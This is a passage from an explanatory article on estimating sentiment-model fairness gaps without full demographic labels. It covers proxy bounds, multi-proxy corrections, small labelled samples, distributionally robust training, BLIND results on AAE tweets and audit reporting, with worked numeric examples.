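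The range is narrow only if the proxy is very informative. If 95% of an area's authors are in the group and the model flags 20% of posts there, the group's rate must be between 16% and 21%. If a second area of equal size has only 5% of its authors in the group, and the model flags 20% of posts there too, the group's rate across both areas could be from 15% to 25%, and so could everyone else's. Even with such extreme segregation, the gap between the two rates could be as large as 10 points in either direction.

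Collecting more posts wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which group wrote which post. An ordinary margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, so a report needs more than a confidence interval to show how uncertain a gap estimated from guessed labels is.

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. All the ranges were wide and contained both the true gap and zero, so the guesses alone could not establish that there was a gap. The ranges were much narrower in a study of drug doses, where the team had genetic information that predicted race very well. Tweets offer no comparable information, so for most sentiment checks the range will probably be too wide to be conclusive. A tester who reports the range would at least avoid presenting 12 points or 40 points as a fact.

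### Combining three weak proxies

Zhu and colleagues try to recover a single number for the gap between groups by using three proxies at once. They guess every person's group with each proxy and count how often each pattern of guesses occurs, such as "A, A, not A". From these counts they work out how common the group is and how often each proxy errs, and then correct the measured gap.

Estimating a group's size and each proxy's error rates requires at least three proxies. With two groups and two proxies, there are five unknowns: the size of the group, and each proxy's error rate for members and for others. The two proxies can produce four patterns of labels, but these give only three independent counts because their shares must add up to 100%. With three proxies, there are seven unknowns and seven independent counts.

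The method needs proxies that do better than chance and whose mistakes are independent of each other among people who truly belong to the same group. The second condition is stricter, and proxies based on the same text are unlikely to meet it. Three dialect detectors, for example, would probably all miss members of group A who write mainstream English. If the detectors always agreed, the calculation would estimate their error rates as zero and leave the exaggerated 40-point gap uncorrected.

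Zhu and colleagues suggest using proxies trained on different data, with a statistical test as a rough check of whether their predictions are independent. The test can't settle the question, since without the true labels nobody can tell whether proxies agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes.

The team tested the method on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Three programs guessed from names whether defendants were Black, with an average accuracy of 69%. The true gap in predictions was about 20 points. Estimates from uncorrected guesses were off by 41% to 51% of the true gap, depending on the prediction model. The correction reduced this error to between 11% and 31%. Chen and colleagues' fractional counting did worse than no correction, with errors of 58% to 67%.

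That is a real improvement, but it came from a simplified version of the method, which assumes that a proxy errs equally often whatever the model predicts. A proxy that finds only dialect writers breaks this assumption, because the sentiment model tends to misclassify the posts that proxy finds. The full version estimates the proxies' errors separately for each prediction, so in theory it can handle such a proxy. On COMPAS its errors were 15% to 45%, and for two of the seven prediction models it was slightly worse than making no correction. It usually beat the simplified version on photographs of faces, where the researchers had added random mistakes designed to be independent.

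Zhu and colleagues also argue that weak proxies protect privacy, since a guess that is often wrong reveals little about anyone. This is true of one guess, but the method needs three for each person and relies on their errors being independent. That independence makes the guesses more revealing when combined. If three such proxies were each right 69% of the time, a majority vote would be right 77% of the time.

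### Asking a few authors

The most dependable way to correct for a proxy's mistakes is to ask some authors which group they belong to and check the proxy against their answers. Awasthi and colleagues tested the simplest version on 2,883 English and German footballers in a video game's database. A model predicted from age and skill whether each player earned more than the median wage, and a second program predicted nationality from the player's name and was wrong 25% of the time. The true gap between nationalities averaged 14 points.

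| Method | Average error in the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Guessed nationality, no correction | 8.3 |
| 100 known nationalities, no guesses | 8.4 |
| Guesses corrected with 100 known nationalities | 5.4 |
| Guesses corrected with 250 known nationalities | 4.6 |

Combining guessed labels with a few known ones worked better than using either alone. The correction was to estimate the factor by which the proxy shrinks the gap, then divide the measured gap by it. This suits the example because a player's name doesn't help predict his age or skill once his nationality and wage are known, so the proxy's errors should be unrelated to the wage model's.

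On the census records, where the two sets of mistakes were related, the corrected estimate was less accurate than the uncorrected one. The same would happen with the dialect detector. Under the formula for random mistakes, the detector's labels should shrink the gap by about 5%, so a tester who trusted the formula would raise the estimate from 40 points to 42, when the true gap is 20.

The tester can avoid this by measuring the proxy's mistakes separately for posts that the sentiment model flagged and posts that it didn't. Of group A's 100 harmless posts, the model wrongly flags 30, and the dialect detector correctly labels 25 of those, or 83%. It correctly labels 25 of the other 70, or 36%. A tester who has learned these two percentages from authors' answers can divide the 25 flagged posts in the "A" pile by 0.83 and the 25 unflagged posts by 0.36. This gives about 30 and 70, and so the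 correct rate of 30%. Awasthi and colleagues give a general formula for this correction that doesn't require the mistakes to be unrelated.

The margin of error also depends on whom the tester asks about their group. If the tester asks 1,000 randomly chosen people who wrote harmless posts, about 100 will belong to group A. Using only those 100 people's posts and ignoring the proxy gives a margin of about 9 points for the group's false positive rate. The margin falls to about 5 points if the tester instead asks 1,000 people whom the detector placed outside group A, half of them with wrongly flagged posts and half with correctly handled ones. This requires that the team already has sentiment labels for a much larger set of posts and has confirmed with a few more questions that the people labelled "A" do belong to the group. Awasthi and colleagues similarly asked for the true labels of the people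 about whom their proxy was least certain. On the census records, this gave an accurate estimate with far fewer labels than asking at random.

The correction works only if the proxy mislabels authors who reply as often as those who don't. If AAE speakers who write mostly mainstream English were less willing to reply, the tester would underestimate how many AAE speakers the proxy misses, and the corrected gap would still be too large.

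## What can be measured with no group labels at all?

Developers can train a sentiment model to protect unidentified groups, but they need to know who belongs to a particular group to measure whether it benefited. Research on "fairness without demographics" often blurs this distinction. In the main studies, researchers trained models without group labels, then used group labels to show that the training had helped. A health department with no labels could use the same training methods but couldn't check whether they helped a particular group.

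### Training for the worst-off posts

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where a post's loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the average loss of the worst-off group above a chosen size, whoever belongs to it. In the simplest version, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, call CVaR, the developer picks the smallest share of posts to protect, α, and minimises

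worst-case loss = average loss over the worst α of the posts.

No group that wrote at least that share of the posts can have a higher average loss.

Suppose ten posts have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0, and α is 20%. The average loss is 0.5, but the worst two posts average 1.6. Another model with a loss of 0.6 on every post would be slightly worse on average but better under DRO, because its worst two posts would average only 0.6.

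Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a more cautious version. It gives the posts unequal weights that average 1, and finds the weights that make the weighted average loss as high as possible, subject to

average of (weight − 1)² ≤ (1/α − 1)².

For α = 20%, the limit is 16. Putting all the weight on one of the ten posts gives an average of 9, which is within the limit, so the worst-case loss is 2.0. In a large dataset, all the weight could fall on one post in 17, or about 6% of posts. A developer who wants to protect groups of 20% could therefore end up with a model shaped by the worst 6% of posts.

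Hashimoto and colleagues were worried that when a service such as autocomplete works badly for speakers of a dialect, they stop using it, so the next version has less of their text to learn from and works even worse for them. To test this, the team had 1,000 online workers each use autocomplete to retype ten tweets from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues, written in either African American English (AAE) or mainstream English. In a simulation based on the workers' answers, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) raised the median satisfaction of the minority AAE group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly for mainstream English. Because the workers were assigned a dialect, the result shows that DRO helped with AAE text but doesn't show whether AAE speakers would be more satisfied.

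### High losses can come from bad labels

A post can have a high loss because the model misreads the writer's dialect, because an annotator picked the wrong label, or because nobody could tell what the writer felt. DRO treats all three cases alike. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases and have little to do with any disadvantaged community. In the example with ten posts, the worst-case loss is 1.6. Leaving out the post with a loss of 2.0 and averaging the next two gives 0.8, so one wrong label could account for half of the worst-case loss.

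Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal records. DRO was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training until they removed about 1,000 of the 5,049 training cases, chosen for their high losses. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, performance fell slightly with ordinary training but sharply with DRO.

Their remedy, DORO, excludes the small share of cases with the highest losses before looking for the worst-off cases. They also tried it on CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled toxic or not.

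| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy for the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Hashimoto's version | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Hashimoto's version with DORO | 90.1 | 67.2 |

The figures for the worst group have margins of error of 1.5 to 4.4 points, so plain DRO had no clear benefit. DORO probably helped a little. But the groups in CivilComments depend largely on which identities a comment mentions, so even this small gain is not evidence that DORO helps with comments written by members of a group.

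Ignoring the highest losses could backfire for dialect. Suppose annotators have labelled a friendly AAE greeting as hostile. A model that reads it correctly gets a high loss, and plain DRO pushes the model hard to copy the annotators' mistake. DORO might sensibly drop the greeting. But if the annotators were right and the model was wrong, DORO might drop the posts the model most needs to learn from. The developer can't tell from the size of the loss whether the label or the model is wrong.

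Newer work has not solved this. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) added wrong labels to CivilComments and tested methods including one that gives extra weight to high-loss comments. That method held up fairly well, but largely because tuning chose nearly equal weights, so it behaved much like ordinary training. In simulations for *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting sometimes shifted errors onto smaller groups in which the condition being predicted was more common.

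### Looking for errors with something in common

Adversarial reweighting tries to separate neglected groups from random mistakes. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train two models against each other. The first does the task. The second sees each example and its correct label, and assigns weights that make the first model's total loss as high as possible. Each example's weight is

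1 + (the second model's score for it ÷ the average score),

so no example drops out entirely. The second model is deliberately simple, which means it can raise the weight of an example only by raising the weight of others like it. If the two worst posts in the example above both contained "finna", it could learn to give more weight to tweets with that word. If they had nothing in common, it would struggle to single them out.

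The team tested the method on three tables of personal records, not on text. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For the worst-off group, AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.881 when predicting income and from 0.790 to 0.798 when predicting law school admission, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. A simple model could predict people's race from the rest of the record with 90% accuracy in the income data and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in COMPAS. This fits the idea that the method works when group membership can be predicted from the rest of the record, though unreliable labels in COMPAS may also explain the drop.

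The method is promising for dialect because AAE shows in a writer's wording. It is much less useful for a cultural group whose members write standard English and differ from others only in complaining more politely.

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, use one model to create groups and sort examples into them. Each group gets its own classifier, which aims to make no more errors on that group than a single shared classifier or any other group's classifier would. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method could beat alternatives that had access to people's real group labels.

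On tweets, this method could help with a phrase that one group uses as praise and others as a complaint, if the surrounding words indicate which use is likely. But the computer chooses groups that suit separate classifiers, and these might be short and long tweets. A small gap between the two would not be evidence of how well the method works for AAE speakers.

### What happened with tweets

*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) provides the best test on sentiment. It uses 100,000 tweets in AAE and mainstream English with emoji-based labels, as in the Moji experiments. While the sentiment model trains, a helper model predicts whether the sentiment model will label each tweet correctly. When the helper can predict this without being given the correct label, the sentiment model may be relying on a shortcut, so BLIND gives that tweet less weight.

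The table shows the results for BERT, with the gap calculated in the same way as for Moji.

| Training method | What it used dialect labels for | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 77.9 | 26.7 |
| BLIND | Nothing | 76.1 | 24.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing the final model | 76.7 | 19.4 |
| Reweighting by dialect | Training | 76.2 | 12.4 |

(Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the first one's mistakes.)

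BLIND closed a tenth of the gap, while the same approach with dialect labels closed more than half. Even a tenth may overstate BLIND's effect. With DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, BLIND reduced the gap from 27.0 points to 24.3, but a control whose helper learned from random labels reduced it to 25.3.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sorts methods by the labels they require and shows that several methods that train without group labels still need them to choose the final model. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to choose their models. They tried several ways of choosing without them and found none satisfactory. Developers who use such methods with no group labels at all may therefore get worse results than the published ones, and would have no way to detect this.

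### What the overall error rate says about a hidden group

Suppose a model mislabels 200 of 1,000 tweets, and an unidentified group wrote 50 of the 1,000. The errors could include all 50 of the group's tweets or none of them, so the group's error rate could be anything from 0% to 100% even though the overall rate is 20%.

The rule that Kallus and colleagues used for each area also gives the range in other cases if the overall error rate replaces the share of posts flagged.

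| Overall error rate | Group's share of posts | Possible error rate for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0% to 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% to 100% |
| 2% | 5% | 0% to 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% to 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 11% to 22% |

Developers would have to get the overall error rate down to 1.5% to guarantee that no group making up 5% of the data had an error rate above 30%. Few sentiment models come close, partly because people disagree about the labels.

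The first two rows also show why DRO's worst case is a poor measure. The overall error rate halves from 20% to 10%, but the worst case for a group of 5% stays at 100%. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose when one counts only right and wrong answers, because the imagined worst-off group then consists entirely of errors. A real community is unlikely to consist of exactly the people whose posts a model misclassifies. Narrowing the range therefore requires some evidence about which posts belong together, such as the proxies that Kallus and colleagues used for their bounds.

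### Searching for clusters of errors

A tester can look for patterns in the model's errors. Software can sort posts labelled for the task into clusters with similar wording, and people can then read the clusters with the highest error rates. Ghosh and colleagues used a broadly similar approach to search for countries' problem words. Alternatively, the tester can train a second model to predict where the first one fails.

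Orgad and Belinkov's helper gives a rough idea of how well such predictions work on tweets. It flagged 22% of the sentiment model's mistakes and wrongly flagged 6% of the tweets that the model got right. If the model is right about 76% of tweets, the helper would flag about one tweet in ten, and just over half of those would be real errors, compared with 24% of all tweets. Reading only the flagged tweets would save a lot of time, but it would miss nearly four fifths of the errors, and a group whose posts were mostly among those missed errors could go unnoticed.

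Searching many clusters also produces false alarms. If a model's true error rate is 20% on every kind of post, and the tester examines 100 clusters of 50 posts each, the worst cluster will typically show an error rate of about 35% by chance. The tester should therefore label new posts of the same kind and measure the error rate again before concluding that the model does worse on them.

Human readers must then work out what the posts in a cluster share. It might be sarcasm, song lyrics or double negatives, and only people who know AAE can reliably say whether a cluster full of "ain't nobody" is a dialect problem. Suppose a cluster contains 60 of the 1,000 tweets, and the model gets 30 of them wrong. If readers could establish that all 50 of the hidden group's tweets were in this cluster, the model must have gotten between 20 and 30 of those 50 wrong. The possible range for the group's error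 rate would narrow from 0–100% to 40–60%.

In practice, readers would be guessing the authors' group from wording, which has all the problems of a proxy. The search also depends on correct sentiment labels. If the annotators misread AAE in the same way as the model, the model's errors will match the labels and the search won't find them as a cluster.

### Using a social network instead of groups

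Liu, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, propose a fairness measure that does not assign anyone to a group. It relies on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. Researchers have found homophily by ethnicity, religion, education, occupation and class, among other traits.

The measure replaces each person's result with an average over everyone in the network, giving more weight to people whose connections suggest that they are similar. It then calculates how unequal these averages are. One version is

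inequality = variance of the averages ÷ (2 × overall average²).

For example, a model might have error rates of 10% and 30% for two dialect communities of equal size. If the network separates the communities perfectly, each person's average equals their own community's rate, and the inequality is 0.125. If only 80% of the weight falls on people's own community, the averages become 14% and 26%, and the inequality drops to 0.045. If connections are unrelated to dialect, everyone's average is 20% and the inequality is zero, even though the model still makes three times as many errors for one community.

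A low score is therefore reassuring only if the tester knows that speakers of the dialect mostly connect with each other, and finding that out requires some dialect labels. A high score is also hard to interpret, because people connect through football or work too. If the model is less accurate on football slang, the score could be high even if the model is equally accurate on every dialect. Liu, Do and colleagues applied the measure to classification, recommendation and access to information, and describe the experiments as a proof of concept. For tweets, a tester would need data on who is connected to whom as well as labelled posts.

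### Testing on texts of known dialect

The health department can test its model on a separate set of tweets in AAE, or on matched pairs, without knowing who wrote the tweets in its own data. This is usually the most informative check available without group labels, because it gives an error rate for a specific dialect.

The result describes the model's accuracy on AAE text, not its effect on AAE speakers. Suppose the model wrongly marks as negative 25% of harmless tweets in AAE and 10% of those in mainstream English. If AAE speakers write 40% of their harmless tweets about the vaccine in AAE, their overall false positive rate is 16%. If they write only 10% in AAE, it is 11.5%. The department doesn't know the share, but it can still narrow the rate to between 10% and 25%, provided that the test tweets resemble its own and the model is as accurate on AAE speakers' mainstream English as on anyone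 else's. Both conditions could fail.

To get group labels for culture and income, testers would usually have to ask the people who wrote the posts. In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023) assume that a small sample with both correct answers and group labels is available for estimating real disparities. They also note that worst-case training often fails to help the groups that are disadvantaged. Orgad and Belinkov recommend collecting a small labelled sample too, and warn that a method like theirs can create false confidence because the remaining bias is hard to see.

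### What to report when some labels are missing

Many checks have group labels for only some users, because others don't state their group. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied such cases using US census data. The audit compared five ways of training a model and recommended the fairest. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training methods and checked whether the recommendation changed.

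The audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons when labels were missing. When Tomar kept all the labels and repeated the audit with different random settings, the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time. The repeats also drew different people from the data, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the changes seen with missing labels may be ordinary instability.

Tomar proposes that every audit report nine things. Three concern what it compared:

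- all the methods it considered
- the rule for choosing between them
- any methods that produced identical predictions

Three help readers judge the numbers:

- how much the results change when the audit is repeated with complete labels
- how many people's labels are missing
- whether some groups are missing more labels than others

The last three concern who is worse off:

- gaps for combined groups, such as Black women
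- the accuracy for the worst-off group
- which group that is, and how often repeating the audit changes the answer

The accuracy figures matter because a model can become more equal by getting worse for everyone, and the gap between groups alone would make that look like an improvement. One method in the study used a different cut-off for each group to even out error rates. The gap shrank, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex.

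Tomar hid labels from the training methods but used them to measure the results, so the nine items don't cover uncertainty about the gap. A sentiment check should cover that uncertainty too. Suppose the department has 1,000 harmless tweets, each by a different author, and 400 of these authors did not state their dialect.

| Authors | Harmless tweets | Wrongly marked negative |
|---|---|---|
| Said they speak AAE | 60 | 18 (30%) |
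| Said they do not | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| Did not say | 400 | 60 (15%) |

Among people who answered, the gap is 20 points. The overall error rate for AAE speakers could be as high as 65%, if they wrote all 60 of the misclassified tweets in the last row and none of the others. It could be as low as 4.5%, if they wrote the other 340 tweets in that row and none of the 60. The department should publish the table, the 20-point gap with its margin of error, and this range. If it believes that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, it should say so and explain why. If nobody stated their dialect, the report should say that the department did not measure the gap, even if the training method was meant to be fair.
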